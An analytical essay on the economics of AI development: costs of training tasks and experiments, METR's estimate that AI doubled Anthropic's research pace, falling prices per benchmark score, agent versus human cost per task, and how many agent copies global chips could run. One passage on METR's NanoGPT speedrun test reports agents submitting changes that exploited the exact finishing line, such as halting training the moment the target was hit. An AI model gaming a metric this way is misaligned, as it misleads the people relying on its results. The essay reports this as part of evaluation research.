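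These tasks can cost more than the final run. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, about seven times the rent for 10²⁶ FLOP. People in the business told Epoch AI for a January 2026 guide that a task usually cost $200 to $2,000. At those prices, $1 billion buys 500,000 to 5 million tasks. Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to write and grade tasks for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it was paying these experts more than $1.5 million a day. At its average rate of about $85 an hour, that buys about 17,600 hours of work a day.

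### Experiments

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. About $2 billion went to running models for users and $5 billion to research and training. Most of the $5 billion paid for experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models.

If researchers test each idea at 1% of the scale of the final training run, a hundred tests cost as much as the run itself. They also have to repeat some tests at a larger scale, because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one, or the reverse.

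Anthropic now spends much more. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Renting the compute for a 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost about 1.4% of what Anthropic spent that quarter.

It is less clear how Anthropic divides the money. In its filing to go public, the company says that its customers, its researchers and the rest of its staff all draw on "a single, fungible pool" of compute. The economist Li Gan (2026) quotes this description in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* and also reports that, in one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to purposes other than serving paying customers. The laboratory is probably Anthropic, because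 the paper takes other details from Anthropic's filing. Dean forecast for the AI 2027 scenario that a leading company would use a similar share of its compute, 72%, for such purposes in 2026.

If that 73% share held in the third quarter, Anthropic used more than $7 billion of computing for purposes other than serving paying customers. That would rent enough chips for about 50 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Besides research, the 73% may cover final training runs, free users and employees' everyday use of Claude. At this rate the company would spend about $29 billion a year, or 29 cents a task if its models do 100 billion tasks. A year of final training runs at $140 million each would add much less.

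Epoch AI used the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres to estimate that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, these chips could together finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 41 hours. A company with that many chips could train such a model every week and still have most of its computing left for experiments and customers.

### Staff and AI labour

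The companies that build these systems employ few people for their revenue but pay them very well. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had about 4,000 employees and that stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee, or $6 billion in all. In May 2026 Epoch AI put annual revenue per employee at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI.

AI now does part of these employees' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that, when given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the company's agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

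An agent that fails more than half the time can still be useful. If it succeeds at 46% of three-hour tasks, it saves an average of 1.4 hours per attempt, so it is worth using if checking the result takes less time than that. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the 46% does not mean that agents could do nearly half of all research.

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, which is as much as a very good salary. OpenAI does not pay list price for its own models, however, and *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a comment on LessWrong, supposes that the true cost is a tenth of that, or $60,000 a year. The same comment notes that the top tenth of researchers by usage had reached at least $7,500 a day by mid-August, double the level five weeks earlier. Even at a tenth of the list price, OpenAI could afford only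 a few more doublings.

Anthropic measures the effect by the amount of code its engineers merge per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The company says in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not the quality. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if each line is as good as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output under every standard economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree. His assumption about quality is a large one, since Demirer and colleagues found that a 180% rise in coding activity elsewhere produced only 30% more software releases.

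### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside study of how much AI is speeding up a developer's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's data. They held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but supplied free use of its models for the analysis.

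Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted that METR's estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, the kind a benchmark can score.

The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how steeply the scores of Anthropic's best models, including unreleased ones, rose before and after October 2025. dprkay reads the graph as showing a rise of about 29 points a year on the line for the later period. The ratio between the two slopes depends on the method of analysis.

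| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval, for uncertainty in the scores | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice; 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |

METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. dprkay redrew the graph with a one-time jump when Claude Mythos appeared and found that the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. A jump is plausible because Mythos was such a large improvement on earlier Claude models, but the jump does not account for all of the acceleration.

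METR then estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes this estimate as subjective and substantially uncertain. Other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though staff saw early signs of such contributions.

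Outsiders cannot check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the evidence it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the assessment harder to verify but defended them as commercially necessary.

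Anthropic's public and private statements also differed. In a public report in August, it said that AI had made its research much faster, though less than twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the company conceded in a private version of the report that the speedup might be more than twofold. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

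### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains that doubling the pace of overall progress implies a much larger gain in research labour. A model's ability depends on its training compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, as in the previous section, the product grows 24-fold. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress, a factor of 24² = 576, into one. If compute still grows only fourfold, efficiency has to rise by a factor of 576/4 = 144, which is 2.8 times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

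Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) supposes that efficiency improves two to three times as fast and treats labour and experiments as equally important. Without more experiments, labour would have to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to perhaps tenfold, because researchers find the easy improvements first and later ones take more work. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The two numbers are close, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

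When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold increase in productivity with an earlier Mythos model, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as making every employee do everything four times faster (Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Greenblatt had expected overall progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

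The economist Karthik Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but disputes the 80%. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more computing to test their extra ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model of Greenblatt's in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

With research compute fixed, labour has to rise 3.5-fold to double progress, because 3.5^0.55 ≈ 2. If research compute doubles too, labour only has to double, and it then accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. As a rough illustration, if METR's 80% covers both AI labour and the computing that Anthropic added to match it, labour's share is 0.55 × 80% = 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half, and says the result does not depend on this equation.

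METR's confidence about training compute does not answer this objection, because the chips used for experiments are a separate matter. But Tadepalli's argument needs research compute to have grown faster than before. Another model shows why steady growth is not enough. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further than Tadepalli and assumes that experiments alone drive progress. If *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is research compute, then

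d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ,

where β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ how much extra experiments help. In the long run *A* grows λ/β times as fast as *E*. To double the pace of progress for good, research compute that used to grow fourfold a year would have to grow 16-fold. Anthropic's total compute spending has grown only about fourfold a year since 2023. A temporary doubling would need less, and Anthropic could also have moved chips from customers to research, but no public figure shows whether it did.

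The dispute is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments only because AI had made its researchers faster, one could still say that AI caused the whole gain. The distinction matters in practice to competitors, because a company that gets equally good AI researchers but no extra chips for them will speed up much less than Anthropic did.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers an explanation for faster AI progress in which AI labour may play little part. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's rate of improvement did not double until late 2025. Because each company sped up once, the industry as a whole did not reach four times its original pace. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after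 OpenAI, whose acceleration came before agents could help much with research.

This fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, and it could explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR quotes one Anthropic researcher whose preferred explanation is a "non-AI factor" that the company redacted. Anthropic's newest models are still on the steeper line, but that does not settle whether AI is the cause, because OpenAI's progress also stayed fast after 2024. METR's case that AI now sustains the pace rests on evidence that the public cannot see. The evidence for the acceleration is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI accounts for 80% of it.

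### What a second developer can copy

Companies with much less money have stayed within months of the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Gan models a scenario in which research speed rises with the square root of research compute. A company with a tenth of the compute would then advance at 1/√10, or 32%, of the leader's speed and fall about eight months further behind every year. The gap between open-weight and closed models has not grown like that, so the followers must be getting much of their progress from the leaders' work.

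Developers can get some of what they need for free. A developer can use published methods, or start from another company's open-weight model and skip the pretraining run. It can also train its model on a better model's answers, if it has access to that model. Once OpenAI had shown that reinforcement learning could produce a reasoning model, other companies knew that the experiments were worth paying for. Developers can also buy many of the tasks and environments, unless a supplier has promised them to one customer.

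Competitors can also use AI labour, by renting the leading coding agents or running an open-weight model that is a few months older. However, they cannot use models that a leader has not yet released, and they have fewer chips for testing the extra ideas.

A company following the leading developers still has to buy or rent chips, prepare its own data and hire engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together. It also has to run its own large-scale tests because, according to Epoch AI, much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that help most in big runs. Anthropic removed from METR's report the kind of detail that would let a follower skip these tests. Matching a recent model may cost a small part of what its first developer spent, but a company trying to overtake the leaders would also have to pay for experiments that fail, since nobody has run them yet.

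## What it costs to have the work done

The price of a task depends mainly on *v*, the cost of running the model, and on how much the developer adds to recover its fixed cost. People quote at least three kinds of price. Developers post the price per token on their websites. The price of a given level of performance is the least that anyone has to pay for, say, a score of 75% on a science exam. The price of a finished task also includes failed attempts and the time of whoever checks the result. Employers care most about the price of finished tasks, but most published figures are for tokens or exam scores.

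The price per token can rise while the cost of a task falls. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini produced about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. Epoch AI found that by December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million tokens for the same score and cost about a third as much. Each token must therefore have cost nearly three times as much.

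### The price of a given score

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the details behind Epoch AI's estimate of a 13-fold fall each year. Epoch AI used five benchmarks covering mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. For each one, it worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over three years, whichever model that required. The cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter. After four quarters, what remains is

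0.53⁴ ≈ 0.079,

or about a thirteenth of the original price.

The price of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. It drops by 66% a quarter at first (75-fold a year) and by 32% a quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). Roodman and Bye suggest that the first developer to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium, until competition removes it. Prices also fell faster on mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than on games (7- to 10-fold).

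The most striking price drop is on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, a score of 75% cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. By Epoch AI's unrounded figures, the price fell 725-fold, or roughly 90-fold a year. That rate is far above average, so it is a poor guide to how the price of other work will change.

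Estimates of this kind used to vary much more. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the price per token for a given score fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) instead multiplied the price of tokens by the number each model used on the whole test. A reasoning model can have a low price per token and still produce an expensive answer, because it uses many tokens. Using prices from April 2024 onwards and many more models, the paper found that the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. On GPQA Diamond, the price of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

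Gundlach and colleagues' evidence is weakest for SWE-bench Verified, the test that most resembles paid work. It requires a model to fix faults in real software. They had only 21 prices for it, from 19 models, and the margin of error was so wide that the price may not have fallen at all.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) accounts for wrong answers by dividing the cost of an attempt by the chance that it is right. If an attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds a quarter of the time, a correct answer costs 40 cents on average. The paper compares this with what a human expert would charge. It found that the cost of solving complex quantitative problems had roughly halved every few months. According to its figures, as quoted by Gundlach and colleagues, the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on the MATH 500 mathematics test but only 3.2-fold a year on the harder AIME 2024.

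Prices can also fall because developers sell at a loss. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, suspected that the curve would be much flatter if it included those losses. Open-weight models offer a partial test, since their hosts have no research costs to recover. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices for these models fell only slightly more slowly than prices for closed models. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they still found a threefold fall each year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Losses may therefore explain some of the decline, but probably not most of it.

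### Prices across the whole market

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. In a sample of 21,024 posted prices for models that handle text and code, the price of any particular model fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Developers usually release a better model at a similar price rather than make an old one cheaper, and an index that follows each model separately misses most of that improvement.

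To include it, Zhu estimated each model's ability from 4,605 benchmark scores and fitted an equation of the form

log(price per token) = *a* + *b* × ability + *m*,

where *m* takes a different value each month. The change in *m* is the change in price for a model of constant ability. It fell by 0.51 a year. These are natural logarithms, and e^(−0.51) ≈ 0.60, so the price fell by about 40% a year. The 95% interval runs from 10% to 59%.

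This fall came entirely from improvements in the models, not from lower token prices. The average posted price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year on the same scale, while the gain in their ability was worth 0.58, which gives 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51.

The decline was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Zhu found no decline from January to July 2026, though seven months is too short a period to rule out a modest decline or rise.

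Zhu suspected that questions from six of the ten benchmarks linking older models to newer ones had leaked into training data, which could make their scores misleading. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but in Zhu's main analysis it reduced the estimated yearly fall in price from 40% to 29%, with an interval that includes no fall. The estimate changed more than the ranking because a price index depends on how much better one model is than another. Other ways of handling errors in the ability scores gave falls of up to 59% a year.

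An earlier version of the paper reported a faster decline of 0.73 a year. Zhu lowered the estimate after finding that the August 2026 prices came from a different kind of source, which caused part of the apparent drop.

Zhu also withdrew the earlier version's result on the price of a completed task. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens each model used per task only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply that count to every earlier month. Prices rise in some of the three resulting series and fall in others, and all three are consistent with no change. They therefore do not show that completed tasks have stopped getting cheaper.

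### Why the estimates differ

The table converts the main estimates to percentages.

| What the customer buys | Change in price per year |
|---|---|
| Tokens from the same model | 7% lower |
| Tokens from a typical model of the same ability | 40% lower |
| Tokens from the cheapest model above a set ability | 37% or 57% lower, depending on the ability |
| The same benchmark score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 80% to 90% lower |
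| The same benchmark score (Roodman and Bye) | 92% lower |
| A whole benchmark run, whichever model takes it | Flat or higher |

Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu's main index covers all the models on sale. A company that always switches to the cheapest adequate model will therefore save more than Zhu's average suggests. But this difference explains only part of the gap between the two estimates, because even the prices of the cheapest models in Zhu's data fell by at most 57% a year.

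The rest probably comes from using fewer tokens and from the choice of scores and dates. Zhu's index measures the price per token, so it would miss most of the saving in the FrontierMath example. Epoch AI's study goes back further and includes scores that models had only just reached, which is when prices fall fastest. Zhu could not test Epoch AI's result directly because the per-task data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest prices.

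A customer who always buys the newest model gets better work but may not pay any less for it. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a model on a benchmark had stayed flat or increased, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. For a few models, one run of SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars.

Company bills have also risen because people give agents more to do. Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It'd Cost Them*, reports that some heavy users run up more than $150,000 a month in token charges. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, said his team's computing cost far more than its employees. These are extreme cases, and Catanzaro's team works on deep learning, which needs a lot of computing anyway. Working out the price of a task would also require knowing how much useful work the money bought.

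### What an agent costs per hour

For longer jobs, it helps to compare an agent's cost with a person's hourly wage. Ord tried to do this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), using a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows as METR lets it spend more on each task. Ord divided the spending per task by the time horizon, so a model that needs $20 a task to reach a two-hour horizon costs $10 an hour. The hours are the time a person would take, however quickly the agent works.

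At first, extra spending lengthens the time horizon more than proportionally, so the hourly cost falls until it reaches what Ord calls the sweet spot, then rises. At their sweet spots, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 cost about $0.40 an hour and o3 cost $40, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Models can do longer tasks than they do at the sweet spot, but at a higher hourly cost. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, or $525 for an attempt with an even chance of failing.

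Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising, which would make long tasks expensive when models first became able to do them. But the chart included few models, and METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the price of o1, an unusually expensive model. Ord suspected the true costs were several times lower.

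Critics who went through METR's records of individual runs in 2026 found that a typical successful run cost about 3% of what a person would have charged. This share did not rise as models' time horizons grew from minutes to hours. The critics looked at tasks close to each model's time horizon and priced the tokens at public rates.

The difference arises largely because Ord divided the spending limit, the most an agent may spend on any one task, by the time horizon. Most runs finish well below that limit. It also has to be high enough for tasks much longer than the horizon, because success on those helps raise the average. GPT-5 needed a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon of between one and two hours, but its median successful run on tasks of that length cost $1.29. According to the critics, Ord's method made the models look 9 to 64 times more expensive than they were.

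To check whether progress depended on expensive runs, the researchers also counted a success only if the run cost less than 1/32 of what it would cost to pay a human for the same task. The time horizon still doubled about every three months.

The critics have the better case on cost, though the 3% figure leaves out failed runs. Half the attempts fail on tasks at a model's time horizon, so if failures cost as much as successes, each success costs about 6% of the human price. Including failures made reasoning models look more expensive but did not create an upward trend.

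The comparison may also overstate how much cheaper agents are than people. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its task lengths are closer to the time a new hire or outside contractor would need. If an experienced employee could do the job in a third of the time, the agent's cost would be 18% of the human cost instead of 6%.

### The cost of a success

The half-life model from *Agent economics* shows how failures add up. Suppose an agent's chance of success halves with every 8 hours of task length, and it costs $10 for each hour the task would take a person. A task of *t* hours then costs

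10*t* × 2^(*t*/8) dollars per success.

A 4-hour task takes an average of 1.41 attempts at $40 each, or about $57. A person paid $80 an hour would charge $320. A 24-hour task takes eight attempts at $240 each, or $1,920, which is the same as the person would charge.

The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success as the last. That may be wrong, since an agent that lacks a necessary skill can fail every time. But the break-even point is the same if the company tries the agent only once and then gives the job to a person. An attempt is worth making as long as its chance of success exceeds its cost divided by the person's fee. Here that is $10/$80, or 12.5%, and the agent's chance of success falls to 12.5% at 24 hours.

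The model also leaves out some savings. *Agent economics* points out that a person can often finish a failed attempt faster than they could do the task from scratch. Tests during the work can catch mistakes early.

### The cost of checking

So far the example assumes that checking whether an attempt succeeded costs nothing. *Agent economics* allows 15% of a person's hourly rate for oversight. At $80 an hour, that adds $12 for each hour of task length, which raises the cost of an attempt from $10 to $22 an hour. The table shows what happens if a person has to check every attempt.

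| Task length | Average attempts | Agent without checking | Agent with checking | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.1 | $11 | $24 | $80 |
| 4 hours | 1.4 | $57 | $124 | $320 |
| 8 hours | 2 | $160 | $352 | $640 |
| 16 hours | 4 | $640 | $1,408 | $1,280 |
| 24 hours | 8 | $1,920 | $4,224 | $1,920 |
| 40 hours | 32 | $12,800 | $28,160 | $3,200 |

Checking lowers the break-even point from 24 hours to about 15 and limits how much a customer gains from cheaper AI. If the agent's price fell 13-fold, the 4-hour task would cost $72 instead of $124, a saving of only 42%. Even a free agent would be worth using only on tasks of up to about 22 hours, because paying a person to check longer ones would cost too much.

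Agents suit software work partly because programs can do much of the checking. If automated tests caught every failure for free, a person would need to review only the version that passed. The 4-hour task would then cost $105 and the 24-hour task $2,208.

Imperfect checks are a bigger problem for long tasks. Suppose the reviewer accepts all good work but misses one failure in ten. For the 4-hour task, 71% of attempts succeed and the reviewer wrongly accepts another 3%, so about 4% of the accepted work is bad. For the 24-hour task, only 12.5% of attempts succeed and the reviewer wrongly accepts 8.75%. The share of accepted work that is bad is then

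8.75 / (12.5 + 8.75) ≈ 41%.

A company that relied on this check would pay for the attempts and the reviews, and would still often get a faulty result. If a mistake could cause serious harm, the company might do better to pay a person even for much shorter tasks.

Splitting a long job into parts can reduce its cost. Six 4-hour tasks with checking cost about $747, compared with $4,224 for one 24-hour task. The saving is smaller in practice, since someone has to divide the work, explain each part and fit the results together. *Agent economics*, which uses more expensive agents than this example, estimates that splitting a 24-hour job would reduce the agent's cost from 4.3 times a person's to between one and two times. Some work, such as planning a strategy or designing a large system, is hard to divide cleanly.

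### Where people become the better buy

Some work, such as making a program faster, can be improved repeatedly, so a simple pass or fail does not suit it. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed measuring such work by an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets because they quickly find the easy improvements, but people do better on large ones because they keep finding new ideas. If an agent's horizon is $3,000, it is a better choice than a person for a $1,000 job but not for a $10,000 job.

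Running the agent again does not solve this. METR compares doing so to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches soon clears them, and a second agent of the same kind finds few apples left.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, competitors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two of the most successful competitors about six of their records. These records took about 140 hours of work and added up to a 9.8% improvement, or 14 hours for each 1%. METR also used an AI model to estimate the effort behind every record and, after correcting for the model's tendency to guess too low, got about 16 hours for each 1%. Valuing the time at $150 an hour, METR rounded the cost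 to $2,500 for each 1%.

METR then gave six agents up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. They could use 32 H100 chips for up to five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their programs. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made the largest improvement, about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%.

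The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate for human work.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR may have underestimated the human cost, since it left out most of the time people spent reading research or discussing ideas. It also counted the cost of the agents' experiments but not the few thousand dollars each competitor had spent on chips. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs, and METR thinks its set-up wasted many of them. But a more efficient set-up would probably not have produced much larger improvements, because the agents ran out of good ideas.

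The contest also shows that some results are harder to check than others. METR ran each supposed improvement at least 40 times to rule out luck. Forty runs of about 86 seconds each on eight chips take just under an hour and cost about $15 at $2 per chip-hour. Judging whether a change is useful outside the contest is harder. The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer rejected some changes because they exploited the exact finishing line, for example by stopping training the moment the model reached the target. METR says that just finding out whether a new method of training frontier models works may take millions of dollars of computing.

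The results already describe older models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, all of which were out by late July. Anthropic said that Opus 5 took 26% fewer steps than Opus 4.8 for similar results and was better at checking its own work. Fewer steps would lower the cost of an attempt, but the expenditure horizon would grow much more if the newer models also produced better ideas.

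METR also tested only agents working alone, while most companies have people work with them. An employee could use an agent for the easy improvements, then take over once another dollar spent on the agent would achieve less than a dollar of the employee's time. That point comes well before the expenditure horizon, so the savings are smaller than an estimate based on the horizon. The employee might save more by also using the agent to test their own ideas, though METR earlier found that people with AI help sometimes do worse than people without it.

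## How many copies the world's chips could run

The chips used to train a model can later run many copies of it at once. The number of copies helps determine whether an early AGI system could serve ordinary people or only a few large customers.

### From training to running

Running a trained model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes, because the chips no longer have to calculate how to adjust the parameters. The chips used for training also have to process trillions of tokens in a few months, far more than one copy of the model could produce in that time.

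A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP that lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, needs chips that can do

10²⁶ / (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

Suppose the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, which takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, and each copy produces 50 tokens a second. One copy then needs 10¹³ FLOP per second, so the chips could run

1.2 × 10¹⁹ / 10¹³ = 1.2 million copies.

At the rates used earlier, that is about 40 copies on each of 29,000 H100s.

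The number of copies depends on the model's design. The Chinchilla rule recommends 900 billion parameters for this budget, and if the model used all of them for every token, the chips could run only about 130,000 copies. The number also depends on speed, because the same chips can run more copies if each one runs more slowly. Dean expected that in late 2027 a leading company would use 6% of its computing to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed.

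### Why memory lowers the number

These figures are for chips that are always calculating. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, because a model writes one token at a time and the chips have to read its parameters again for each one. A developer can run hundreds of copies together so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them. But each copy also has its own cache, a record of the text it has processed so far, which the chips also have to read for every token.

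Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Its cache takes up about 35 kilobytes per token, so an agent that has processed 128,000 tokens needs about 4.5 GB. At 50 tokens a second, the chips have to read

4.5 GB × 50 ≈ 224 GB per second

for that agent alone. An H100 can read about 3,350 GB a second on paper, but Epoch AI found that real systems get only about 30% of the rated speed, or roughly 1,000 GB. That is enough for four or five copies instead of 40. Memory therefore cuts the number roughly tenfold, from 1.2 million copies to about 120,000.

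The cut is smaller for short tasks. With 25,000 tokens in the cache, the same chip could serve about 20 copies. Developers can also have a small model guess the next few tokens and the large model check them all at once, which gets several tokens from one reading of memory. Very long sessions reduce the number of copies. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) says that long agent sessions now dominate the work of running models, and its benchmark includes sessions of a million tokens. One H100 could not read a cache of that size 50 times a second.

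Epoch AI also estimated the total output of the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 if they all ran Kimi K2.6. These 3.4 million chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The last column divides their output by 50 tokens a second.

| Input for every 1,000 tokens of output | Output per second | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens | 400 million |
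| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens | 120 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens | 10 million |

The 10 million figure is probably too low for agents. Epoch AI assumed that the chips reprocess the whole input for each request, but an agent can keep most of its cache from one step to the next.

### The chips shipped through 2027

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many agents the chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, explain that the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips use, limits how many chips companies can make. Epoch AI therefore started with projected memory shipments and worked out how many chips they would supply, counted as equivalents of Nvidia's GB300. It then multiplied:

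agents = number of chips × agents per chip.

An agent here means one continuously running session of a model. For the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, Epoch AI estimated the number of agents per chip from benchmarks of how fast hardware can run it. Its estimate also uses the cost of an hour of agent time, presumably because developers of closed models publish less.

The world's chips could run an estimated 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. Of the five models, Claude Fable 5 was the most demanding, with room for 30 to 60 million agents, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the least, with room for 1.9 billion. The chips' total memory speed gives a rough check. Epoch AI has separately estimated that the AI chips shipped so far can read 68 to 75 million terabytes a second. At 30% of that speed and 224 GB a second per agent, they could run 90 to 100 million copies of Kimi K2.6 in long sessions.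 That is within the range for frontier models, although Kimi is probably smaller than the largest of them.

Agents can work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so Epoch AI's conversion amounts to

168 / 40 = 4.2 workers per agent.

The frontier agents would thus supply as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time workers, and the DeepSeek agents as many as 8 billion. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The conversion counts only hours, so it ignores that agents often work faster than people and that some of what they produce is useless.

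If 33 to 171 million agents were shared equally, each person on earth would get 6 to 30 minutes of agent time a day. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, each person would get about five and a half hours. A household could therefore get plenty of help from a cheap model while the best one remained scarce.

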